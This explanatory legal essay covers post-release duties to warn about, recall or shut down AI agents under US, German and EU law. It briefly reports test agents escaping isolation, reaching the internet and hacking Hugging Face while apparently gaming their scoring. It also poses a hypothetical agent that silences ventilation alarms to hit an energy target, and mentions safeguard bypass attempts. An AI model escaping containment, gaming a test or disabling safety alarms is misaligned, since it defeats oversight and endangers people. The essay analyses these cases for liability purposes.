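# Legal duties to monitor, recall or shut down AI agents after release

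## AI agents in use and the legal terms for watching and stopping them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as code, accounts or devices, with limited human supervision. Companies that sell agents, and organisations that use them, may owe legal duties long after release. An agent can start to misbehave once it is in use, or its users can discover that it has misbehaved all along. Someone has to notice the misbehaviour, judge how dangerous it is, tell the people exposed to it and, if necessary, stop the agent. Lawyers disagree about who must do this. Some would keep a maker's duties after sale narrow, while others would have them last as long as the maker controls the product. Still others would rely on public authorities with the power to order a halt. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between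 makers and users.

### Agents and the companies behind them

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent has access to tools. If it has access to the file system, for example, it can delete a file rather than only explain how to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a system had to work with little oversight, break a broad objective into smaller ones, change things in its environment and handle instructions that leave the details open. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls without human help and having permission to write to a computer as well as read from it.

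Supervision can vary within one product. A business may check every setting while configuring an agent, then leave it to run whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Staufer and colleagues found six products that often work this way, with no human involvement during the task.

Agents fail in different ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These were mostly failures of competence, and they worked against the goal of making a profit.

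In goal-directed misbehaviour, an agent breaks a limit because doing so serves its task or aim. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them. OpenAI had not released these agents to customers, but the pattern matters for agents in use because, unlike a random error, which may never recur, this kind of misbehaviour is likely to happen again wherever an agent pursues the same goal under the same limit.

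An agent usually involves several parties. A model provider trains the underlying model. Another company may build the agent by adding instructions, memory and tools, and then sell it. Both companies are providers, which means they develop an AI model or system and supply it under their own names. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work. A cloud company may own the computers that run the model and the agent. A person harmed by the agent may be a customer of one of these companies, or may have no contract with any of them.

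Sometimes one company fills several roles, as OpenAI does by making both the model and the software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business software company, sells agents that run on OpenAI's models and lets its customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. In a companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure. Consequently, Perez writes, halting an agent at one point in the chain may leave the activity running at another.

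### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a model provider can do after release depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and every request from an agent goes through them, so the provider can alter the model, add a filter or cut off a customer. Hosting can also let the provider learn how the model is being used. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 and required 30 days' retention of customer data to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

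The same model soon showed how far a host's control reaches. On June 12, three days after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber-defenders. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. All customers had lost access by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. A manufacturer of gas heaters could not withdraw its product from hundreds of millions of people in a day, then alter and return it within three weeks.

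A company that controls a model still does not control every agent that uses it. Nine of the 30 products in the survey by Staufer and colleagues let customers choose among models from different providers, so an agent cut off from one model might continue with another. Cutting off access also does not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment or changing a setting.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. The provider can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot change or delete the copies they have downloaded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the release of weights as irreversible. The Singapore Consensus adds that users can remove such models' safeguards fairly easily.

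Two mixed cases cause confusion. If a company publishes the software that turns a model into an agent but keeps the model on its own servers, it can still cut off the agent's access to the model. If a cloud company runs another developer's open-weight model for its customers, the cloud company can switch off that service, but the developer cannot.

The developer of the model behind the best-known agents usually keeps control of it. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which are closed models. That could change, as the Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

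### Compensation and orders

Tort law is the part of private law that determines when one person must compensate another for harm. It gives someone injured by an AI agent two main routes to compensation.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take reasonable care.
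- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable company would have done in the same position, given how likely and how serious the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent it.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to attach responsibility.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as physical injury or damage to property.

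Much of the argument about conduct after release concerns notice, meaning what a company knows, or what the law treats it as knowing, about a danger. A company with no reports and no reason to look for trouble may have acted reasonably in doing nothing, but doing nothing after a credible report may be a breach. Some courts also recognise a post-sale duty to warn, under which a seller must tell users of a danger that it learned of, or should have learned of, after the sale. Causation is then awkward to prove, because the claimant has to show that a warning would have arrived in time and that somebody would have acted on it.

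Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Lawyers traditionally distinguish three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design; design defects, which affect every item; and inadequate warnings. They have also traditionally judged a product by its condition when it left the maker's hands. That approach suits products that stay the same after release, such as ladders, better than AI agents that their providers keep changing.

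Scholars disagree about how well these rules fit AI agents. Many hold that the ordinary rules of causation do not work for unpredictable and opaque systems. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disagrees and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether proper treatment would have helped the patient. Herbosch accepts that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects fits AI badly, but proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. On this view, existing tort law can cover AI agents with some adjustments.

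Whichever route a claimant takes, the usual remedy is damages, which is money awarded after the harm at the request of the person who suffered it. The prospect of paying may well persuade a company to stop a dangerous agent, but the award itself does not require the company to do so. Courts can also issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop doing it, but somebody must first bring a case and persuade a judge.

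A regulator with the necessary legal power can order a company to act before anyone has been hurt, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys. In product law, this regulator is the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market and can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall them. These orders do not compensate people who have been harmed. How far an order can go also depends on the statute behind it, which was unclear for the June 2026 directive. The government invoked national-security powers and export controls, but Perez notes that it neither published the directive nor stated its exact legal basis. Anthropic complied but objected that the government should block unsafe deployments only through a transparent statutory process.

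### Ways of intervening

Companies and authorities can respond to a dangerous agent with measures that vary widely in force. People don't distinguish between these measures in everyday speech, and neither do companies. The measures differ mainly in what happens to agents that customers are already using.

| Measure | What it does | Agents already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells users about a danger | Keep running unchanged |
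| Update | Changes the model, the agent's software or its permissions | Keep running in altered form, once the change reaches them |
| Suspension | Halts use for a time, with the possibility of a return | Stop for now |
| Withdrawal | Stops further supply of a product that is still in the distribution chain | Keep running |
| Recall | Gets a product back from its users or, under the EU AI Act, takes a system out of service or disables its use | Leave service |
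| Shutdown | Ends the operation of a running system | Stop |

Withdrawal is the easiest of these terms to misread. Taking an agent off a company's website stops new customers from getting it but does not affect customers who already have it. Recall was developed for physical products that people could return to a shop, so the term has to be adapted for software. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In the table's terms, the events that followed were a suspension, an update and then a return to service.

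Shutdown is something done to a running system, while recall and withdrawal are legal measures aimed at a product. An operator may shut down one agent in one building without recalling anything, and a recall of hosted software may require thousands of shutdowns. Perez distinguishes two degrees of stopping, a hard stop that revokes the agent's identity and authorisations and a soft stop that removes its permissions or its access to tools.

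The person closest to a problem may have no precise way to stop the agent causing it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four others, all of which can run on their own. Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent or retract the whole deployment. The survey relied almost entirely on public documents, so some of the missing controls may exist, but a control that customers can't find in the manual is of little help in an emergency.

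### The responsibility gap

Legal duties after release also bear on an older philosophical problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn and act on their own can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among different courses of action.

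The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. A person who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to explode. This transfer of responsibility breaks down when a machine learns in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use, and the passenger did nothing wrong.

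Part of Matthias's argument does not depend on whether the agent learns. Matthias argues that an autonomous agent acts beyond its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may find out about a fault only much later and be unable to step in. Most of the article treats moral and legal responsibility together. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might still be to blame for selling a lift like the one in the article's example without proper warning of its dangers.

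Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, and its targeting system has no fault. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and in any case they could neither predict nor control what the machine would decide after learning from experience. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. Blaming the commanding officer seems more reasonable, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell does not select its target, and the more the aircraft makes that choice itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

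Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument is about killing in war, where he thinks someone must be able to answer for each death, and it only partly applies to commercial software. Strict liability can make a company pay without finding it blameworthy, so the gap in responsibility matters most for negligence, which requires fault. Both philosophers also describe makers who have given up most of their control over the machine, and later writers dispute whether the argument applies to a company that can still monitor its product and switch it off.

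### The building agent

A hypothetical case illustrates these terms. A hosted agent cuts energy use in 400 buildings. On day 20, a manager reports that the agent silenced a ventilation alarm that interfered with its energy target. By day 34, there have been three such reports. On day 48, carbon monoxide poisons a tenant in a different building.

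## The view that a maker's duties after sale should stay narrow

If the poisoned tenant sued the building agent's provider in an American court, the judge would probably focus on the agent as it was on the day of its release and give less weight to the reports that arrived between days 20 and 34. Under American common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, courts assess a product mainly by its condition when the maker sold it and by what the maker knew or should have known then. For dangers discovered later, most states require the maker to do little more than warn users.

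One good reason for this approach is that makers control how a product is built only until they sell it. Afterwards the owner may alter it, neglect it or sell it on, and the maker may not know where it is. Judging a product by the standards of a fixed date also gives jurors a question they can answer, such as whether a machine was reasonably safe by the standards of 1964. Without a fixed date, every advance in safety would make older machines look defective, and makers would in effect insure everything they had ever sold. People who hold this view don't want dangerous products to stay in use, but they think legislatures and regulators, rather than juries, should decide when a company has to repair or recall them.

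### The duty to warn

The post-sale duty to warn goes back to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959). Soon after the 1953 Buicks went on sale, mechanics found that the power brakes could fail suddenly because a seal let the brake fluid escape. Buick supplied its dealers with almost 8,000 repair kits in the last quarter of 1953 and told them to replace the part for free whenever one of the cars came in, but nobody told the owners. Clifford Wentworth, the assistant service manager at one dealership, testified that the matter was "a hush thing" and that Buick had not let him write to customers. In January 1954 an owner whose brakes had failed brought his car to that dealership. Wentworth forgot about the brakes, tried to move the car and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who had to have it amputated.

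The court held that General Motors could be negligent even if it had made the brakes with reasonable care, because it had to warn buyers once it discovered a hidden defect that endangered life. The company objected that a warning would have made no difference, since the owner already knew his brakes had failed. The court thought a prompt warning would probably have led him to repair them before they failed. Buick's general service manager also said that the company did not know who all the owners were or where to find them, an excuse that has shaped the law ever since.

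The same difficulty arose in the Iowa Supreme Court's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999). In May 1993 a farmer, Leo Lovick, stood under the raised wing of a borrowed cultivator to remove its safety pin, and the wing fell on him. The machine was one of about 35,000 and had passed through at least two owners since Wil-Rich built it in 1981. Wil-Rich heard of the first such accident in 1983 and later received eight more reports. A competitor, Deere & Company, started a programme in 1983 to find the owners of its own similar cultivators and offer them a new warning label and a safety latch. Wil-Rich knew about this by 1987 but did not start its own campaign until 1994, mainly because it found past buyers hard to trace.

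A jury awarded about $2 million, including $500,000 in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The Iowa Supreme Court agreed that makers can owe a duty to warn after sale and that the long delay could justify punitive damages, but it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given the jury much the same test that applies to warnings at the time of sale. A maker's burden can change radically once it no longer controls the product, so the jury should have considered how hard it was to find and warn the owners.

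For the new test, the court adopted section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, and they bind no one until a court adopts them. Two of the leading figures behind this one, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, were wary of post-sale warnings and called them a "monster duty", as Law Journal Newsletters (2003) recounts. They wanted to set clear limits. Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after sale only if a reasonable person in its position would have warned, which requires all four of these conditions:

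1. The seller knows of a substantial risk that the product will hurt people or damage property, or reasonably should know of it.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

### Applying the four conditions to a hosted agent

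These conditions protected companies that had lost track of their products, but the provider of a hosted agent, such as the building agent, is in a very different position.

Knowledge is the condition most open to argument. By day 34 the provider has three reports of silenced alarms. The provider might call the risk speculative because nobody has been hurt, but ventilation alarms protect people's lives. Under the words "should know", a company cannot escape liability simply by leaving its reports unread. The ordinary law of negligence determines how many reports are enough.

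Identifying the users is easy, because every building operator has an account. Most of them have probably never seen the agent silence an alarm, so the provider can also assume they don't know about the danger. The tenants don't have accounts, but a warning to the building manager may be enough to protect them. Identifying users is harder when one company supplies the model and another sells the agent, because the model provider may know only the seller. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the maker of a motor inside a ventilator had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a fire hazard. A model provider could argue that it is in the same position as the motor maker.

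A maker can warn every account holder within minutes, by email or on the agent's control panel, but whether customers can act on the warning depends on the product. A manager who can remove the agent's access to the alarms has an obvious remedy. However, Staufer and colleagues found that some agents have no documented way for a customer to pause or stop them, and a warning about one of those agents would be of limited use.

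The last condition compares the risk with the burden of warning. Sending 400 emails costs almost nothing, but deciding what to write is harder. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that developers of medical AI have to disclose known failures and uncertain outputs without overstating the risks or making the tool useless. Customers who receive weekly alerts may also stop reading them. Neither problem is a good reason not to warn customers about an agent that turns off safety alarms.

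On these facts, the provider should probably have warned its customers before day 48, even under the narrow view. The answer could be different for an open-weight model, because its developer may not know who has downloaded it.

### Why courts stop at a warning

Most American courts have refused to require a maker to do more than warn, and a warning alone would leave an AI agent running. The leading explanation for this refusal is the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995).

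In 1986 a press crushed the thumb of Michael Gregory, a sheet metal worker. He had bent down to pick up a fallen piece of metal, rested one hand where the machine shapes the metal, and pressed the foot pedal. The press's maker, Cincinnati, had built it in 1964 without guards on the pedal or the pressing area. It had since sent Gregory's employer nearly 30 mailings about safety options and other updates. The trial judge told the jury that a maker who discovers a design defect after sale must take reasonable steps to correct it, and the jury awarded $1 million.

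The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that makers have no continuing duty to repair or recall. It reasoned that if the press was already defective in 1964, Gregory could recover in full on that ground, and a second duty would only confuse the jury with evidence about later technology. If the press was reasonably safe in 1964 and only looked dangerous beside newer machines, there was no original defect for a continuing duty to correct. The court added that requiring makers to update old products would discourage them from developing safer ones, and that legislatures and agencies are better able to weigh the costs and benefits of a recall.

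The court allowed for an exception where a maker takes on the duty itself or has a "special, controlling relationship" with the product's owner. It cited a Texas case in which a service station authorised by Bell Helicopter sold a helicopter it owned without fitting the safer tail rotor that Bell had developed by then. Cincinnati, by contrast, had made only two service calls in more than 20 years. A provider that hosts its own AI agent is in constant contact with it, so it might well fall within this exception.

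Some of the judges in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* would have gone further. In dissent, Justice Michael Cavanagh endorsed a continuum of duties, from warning to recall to repair, depending on factors such as the product's price, the number sold and the size of the danger. A separate opinion quoted a treatise's similar view that a maker's responsibility might range from sending a letter to supplying a corrective device. Michigan law also leaves the question open. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 600.2948* (1978) preserves a maker's or seller's duty to use reasonable care after a product has left its control. A Michigan appeals court has since relied on that provision to revive a claim about a seller's later conduct, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*.

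Section 11 of the Restatement largely follows the majority view. It makes a seller liable only for failing to take reasonable care in a recall that the government specifically ordered under a statute or regulation, or that the seller chose to undertake. Without such an order, a company that receives alarming reports and recalls nothing is not liable under section 11, although it may still be liable under section 10 for failing to warn. The rule for voluntary recalls is based on the assumption that sellers often begin them to avoid a government order, and should therefore complete them.

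The Kentucky Supreme Court thought even this went too far. *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co* (2003) arose from a 1994 accident in which a baggage vehicle hit a forklift driven by Michael Ostendorf, an airport worker. The forklift tipped over and pinned his foot. Clark had built the forklift in 1980 without a driver restraint, which industry standards did not then require. In 1983 Clark developed a seat with a restraint and offered to fit it to older forklifts for free. Clark said it had notified Ostendorf's employer, Delta Airlines, but Delta denied receiving the notice.

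The Kentucky Supreme Court held that Clark had no duty to retrofit a forklift that was not defective when sold. It also refused to adopt section 11, reasoning that a company that could be sued for an honest but incomplete recall might wait for a government order that never came. Clark would be liable for its retrofit campaign only if it had made the danger worse, taken over a duty that Delta owed to Ostendorf, or led Delta or Ostendorf to rely on the campaign. Ostendorf could still argue at trial that the original design was defective.

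The Kentucky court also described a minority of cases that reached the opposite result. One federal court required the maker of an aircraft engine to correct a dangerous design defect or, if it could not do so fully, at least to warn users. An Arizona court found a duty to retrofit a mining shovel, partly because the company had sold only 120 of them and could easily reach the owners. So some judges have required more than a warning when the danger was great or the remedy was practical.

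### When the remedy is a remote change

Courts in these cases give four reasons for the narrow rule: recalls are costly, regulators have better information, a broader duty might punish makers for improving their products, and the law of defective design already offers protection. Some of these reasons are weaker than others when a provider can change an agent remotely.

Cost is the weakest of these reasons. The courts had in mind campaigns to trace machines, ship parts and pay mechanics, which the Kentucky Supreme Court thought could cost millions of dollars. A hosted provider can block the building agent's access to alarm controls in all 400 buildings at once. The provider still has to design and test the change, and a hasty one could cause new failures. Customers also lose out when a provider shuts down a service, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. But the burden depends on the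 remedy, and removing one permission is much less of a burden than withdrawing the whole agent. As early as 1962, one legal scholar argued that makers should supply past buyers with a safety device if it was easy to attach and would remedy a real danger. The Michigan Supreme Court quoted this argument but did not follow it.

The argument about regulators is stronger. A jury in the tenant's case would hear a lot about one poisoning and much less about the other 399 buildings, where the agent may have worked well. A regulator could look at all 400. But the argument holds only if a regulator with the right powers exists. The federal laws cited in *Gregory* cover consumer products, motor vehicles, and drugs and medical devices, and Congress did not write them with AI agents in mind. On day 34, the provider would probably know more about this agent than any public body.

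The fear of punishing improvement is also weaker for hosted agents. Cincinnati's old presses stayed in factories for decades, so every new safety feature made them look worse. A hosted provider can move all its customers to the safer version and leave few old copies behind. But if knowing about a danger creates a duty to fix it, a company may monitor its agents less closely. Sharkey, a law professor, expects the opposite. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that the threat of lawsuits makes companies look for risks, as it does for drug makers, and that section 10 prevents AI developers from testing a model before release and then ignoring what happens to its users. Which prediction proves right may depend on how strictly courts apply the words "should know".

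The argument from defective design has little to do with cost, and I would not expect a cheap remedy to weaken it much.

If the agent's training had already disposed it to silence alarms, it was defective on the day of its release, and the tenant may be able to recover without relying on any later duty. Every update is also a new release, so a court could apply the same test to the agent as updated. But the narrow rule requires only a warning when the provider could not reasonably have foreseen the danger at release, learned of it afterwards and could have removed it easily. A claim for defective design also compensates the tenant only after the poisoning, whereas removing the agent's access on day 34 might have prevented it.

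### Whether an agent is a product

All of this assumes that an agent is a product. Sections 10 and 11 apply to companies that sell or distribute products, as does strict liability. Courts have traditionally treated services differently, partly to protect professionals such as doctors and architects from liability without fault. They have often classified software as a service rather than a product.

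In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that the design of a chatbot app, Character A.I., had caused her son's death. A federal court in Florida treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). The court also found that she had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the companies she sued had created a foreseeable risk they could control. This early ruling decided whether her claims could proceed, not whether the app was defective. In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for immediate appeal.

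Later developments point in the same direction without settling the matter. In February 2026 a California court grouped several lawsuits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield see this as a sign that courts are receptive to such claims, but grouping cases under that title is an administrative step that does not determine whether ChatGPT is a product. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for negligence in the design and operation of their platforms. A negligence claim does not require the platform to be a product, and in 2023 a California court had already allowed such claims against social media companies while holding that their platforms were not products.

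The reasoning in *Garcia* may suit agents better than chatbots. An agent that silences an alarm is taking an action, and a company would struggle to describe that as expressing an idea. Sharkey would drop the formal distinction and let product claims proceed where a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

If an agent is classed as a product, an injured person can seek strict liability, but the agent is judged as of the date of sale. If it is classed as a service, the claimant has to prove carelessness, but can rely on anything the provider did or failed to do while the service was running. Contracts can also limit a developer's duties. Hogan Lovells describes a case in which the developer of heart-disease software owed no duty of care over scan readings and diagnoses because its licence left final responsibility for them with the clinic.

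Classifying an agent as a product also doesn't help much when the agent causes only financial loss. In *Straight v. Hagie Manufacturing* (2026), a farm sprayer's axle broke after the maker had issued two letters about cracking in the machine's legs. The owners denied receiving the letters and sued for failure to warn, among other claims. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was to the sprayer and the chemicals in it, which the Iowa Court of Appeals treated as part of the machine. The court dismissed every claim because tort law generally leaves purely economic losses to contract. The same rule could bar a tort claim by a business whose agent gives away its stock.

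The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, would change some of this. It would treat every AI system as a product and count financial and reputational injury as harm. Its definition of design includes unexpected behaviours that appear in a system, which could cover much goal-directed misbehaviour. Developers could not use contracts to waive claimants' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability, and courts could issue injunctions as well as award damages. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

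The bill had not become law by the end of August 2026, when PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

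The AI LEAD Act is broad, but it keeps the traditional focus on the time of sale. It creates no separate duty to warn after release or to recall a system. A claimant alleging strict liability would have to show that the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". In a claim about warnings, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left the developer's control. That wording suits a cultivator, which leaves its maker's control when it is sold, but a hosted model stays on its developer's servers. A court could treat the release date as the moment when control ended, and ignore the three reports about the building agent. It could also find that the model had never left the developer's control, but the bill does not make clear which date would then count.

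## The view that a maker who keeps control keeps the duty

Under the narrow view, a maker's duties shrink at sale because its control usually ends there. The broader view is that the duty should last as long as the control does. On this view, the provider of a hosted agent is more like a landlord than the builder of a press. Courts have long held landlords responsible for the parts of a building they keep control of, such as shared stairs.

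*Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), by the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith, gave an early and influential version of this argument. Smith uses "proximity" to mean the information, access and control that sellers have over their products, the people who use them and how they are used. The Restatement calls warning past buyers "daunting" and refers to "potentially crushing burdens". Smith replies that this description partly predates the modern web. By the time of the article, a phone company could find a customer's handset whenever it wanted, and Microsoft was updating home computers several times a month. If the law excused sellers because they could not reach their customers, that reason weakens as customers become easier to reach.

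Smith wrote mainly about connected cars, and was predicting where American courts might go rather than describing settled law. The argument fits hosted agents even better than cars. If the three reports about the building agent came from different buildings, each manager saw a single incident, and only the provider could see the pattern. The provider was also the only one that could search its records of the other buildings for silenced alarms or retrain the model. Leaving the problem to customers would mean relying on the people with the least information and the fewest tools to fix it.

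### The German duty to monitor

German courts reached a similar position decades ago, in cases that did not involve software. Under the general negligence rule of the German Civil Code, a maker must monitor its products after selling them. It must collect and assess the complaints it receives and also look for problems itself, for example by following accident reports and scientific journals.

In 1981 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled in a case about two fungicides used against apple scab. Growers had sprayed their orchards as usual, but the fungus had become resistant and the crop suffered. The court held that makers must watch for dangers that emerge only in use. Even if a product's only fault is that it doesn't work, its maker may have to warn users, because those who trust it won't use an effective alternative.

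In 1986 the court extended the duty to cover accessories made by other companies. A motorcyclist had died after his Honda became unstable at high speed, and the suspected cause was a handlebar fairing from another manufacturer. The court held that a maker may have to monitor how its product behaves with accessories that customers commonly fit, and warn customers about dangerous combinations.

Both rulings carry over well to AI agents. An agent may be safe until a customer connects it to a new tool or the systems around it change, so testing it in isolation before release would not satisfy this duty. The building agent's provider would have to read the three reports and then search for others.

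A maker's duty to monitor its product does not by itself require it to pay for repairs. In 2008 the court heard a case about electrically adjustable beds that a care insurance fund had supplied to patients. Officials had found that beds of this kind could catch fire or trap patients, so the fund paid to have them refitted, sued the maker for the cost, and lost. The court accepted that a maker must sometimes do more than warn, for instance when a warning would not enable users to protect themselves. But tort law protects people from injury and does not entitle a buyer to a sound product at the maker's expense, which is a matter for the contract of sale. The fund knew about the danger and could have the beds repaired, so the maker did not have to pay.

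This reasoning leaves more room for a duty to fix hosted agents than it did for beds. An insurer can hire someone to refit a bed, but a customer cannot retrain a model on its provider's servers. If customers also cannot restrict the agent, then after a warning they must either accept the danger or stop using the service. A German court might still decide that they should stop using the service.

### Control in the new Product Liability Directive

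The German duty is part of negligence law, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

The Directive also largely settles whether software is a product in Europe. Its definition of a product now includes software, and its preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles, mentions AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. A company that develops a product, or puts its own brand on one, is a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) accordingly treats a business that sells an AI agent under its own name as the agent's manufacturer.

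It is unclear whether the Directive covers some AI systems, because information is not a product. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, questions whether it covers a stand-alone chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The article also suggests that AI systems must generally form part of a machine or device, which is hard to reconcile with the preamble's reference to stand-alone software. An agent that runs ventilation equipment fits this narrower reading more easily than a chatbot.

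Under the definition of "manufacturer's control", a manufacturer controls the changes it makes itself and those it authorises or consents to, such as an update from another company. It also keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. A provider therefore cannot end its responsibility by neglecting an agent it could still repair.

A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. If a building manager links the agent to an alarm system that the provider never approved, the provider does not become responsible for the alarm system. The provider still has to allow for the foreseeable effects of other products on its agent.

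### How courts judge an agent that changes

Under article 7 of the European Union's Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On that basis, the maker of Matthias's lift could not defend itself by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

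Izquierdo Grau would limit this factor to generative AI because it keeps learning in use, but the parameters of a hosted language model usually stay fixed between updates. An agent changes in use mainly through its stored notes, its tools and the material it reads. The words "acquire new features" seem broad enough to cover these changes.

The date of the assessment matters just as much. Courts assess an ordinary product as it was when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, article 7 instead uses the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control. This wording is awkward for a hosted agent, which may never leave the manufacturer's control. The most sensible reading is that a court should judge the agent as it was when it caused the harm, including everything the provider had changed or failed to change by then. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would tie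 strict liability to the time of sale or distribution.

Courts also take account of recalls and other safety interventions by a public authority or the company itself. An intervention counts as evidence but does not create a presumption that the product was defective. A new update also does not by itself prove that the previous version was defective. These provisions partly address the Michigan Supreme Court's concern that a broad duty would discourage makers from improving their products.

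Warnings protect a maker less under the Directive than under American law. According to its preamble, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The building agent's provider might have met its duty under section 10 of the Restatement by emailing all 400 customers on day 34, but the poisoned tenant could still claim compensation under the Directive.

### Defects that appear after release

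A manufacturer can normally escape strict liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) of the Directive removes this defence when the defect is due to one of the following, and the cause lies within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety
- a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions
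- a substantial modification of the product.

Suppose the building agent was safe at release. If an update on day 10 made it pursue its energy target more aggressively and so silence alarms, the defect came from the update. If the agent learned to silence alarms while in use, the defect still lies in software that the provider controls, and the preamble expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms. If the agent became dangerous only because the buildings' equipment changed, the tenant could point to the lack of an update that would have blocked the agent's access to the alarms.

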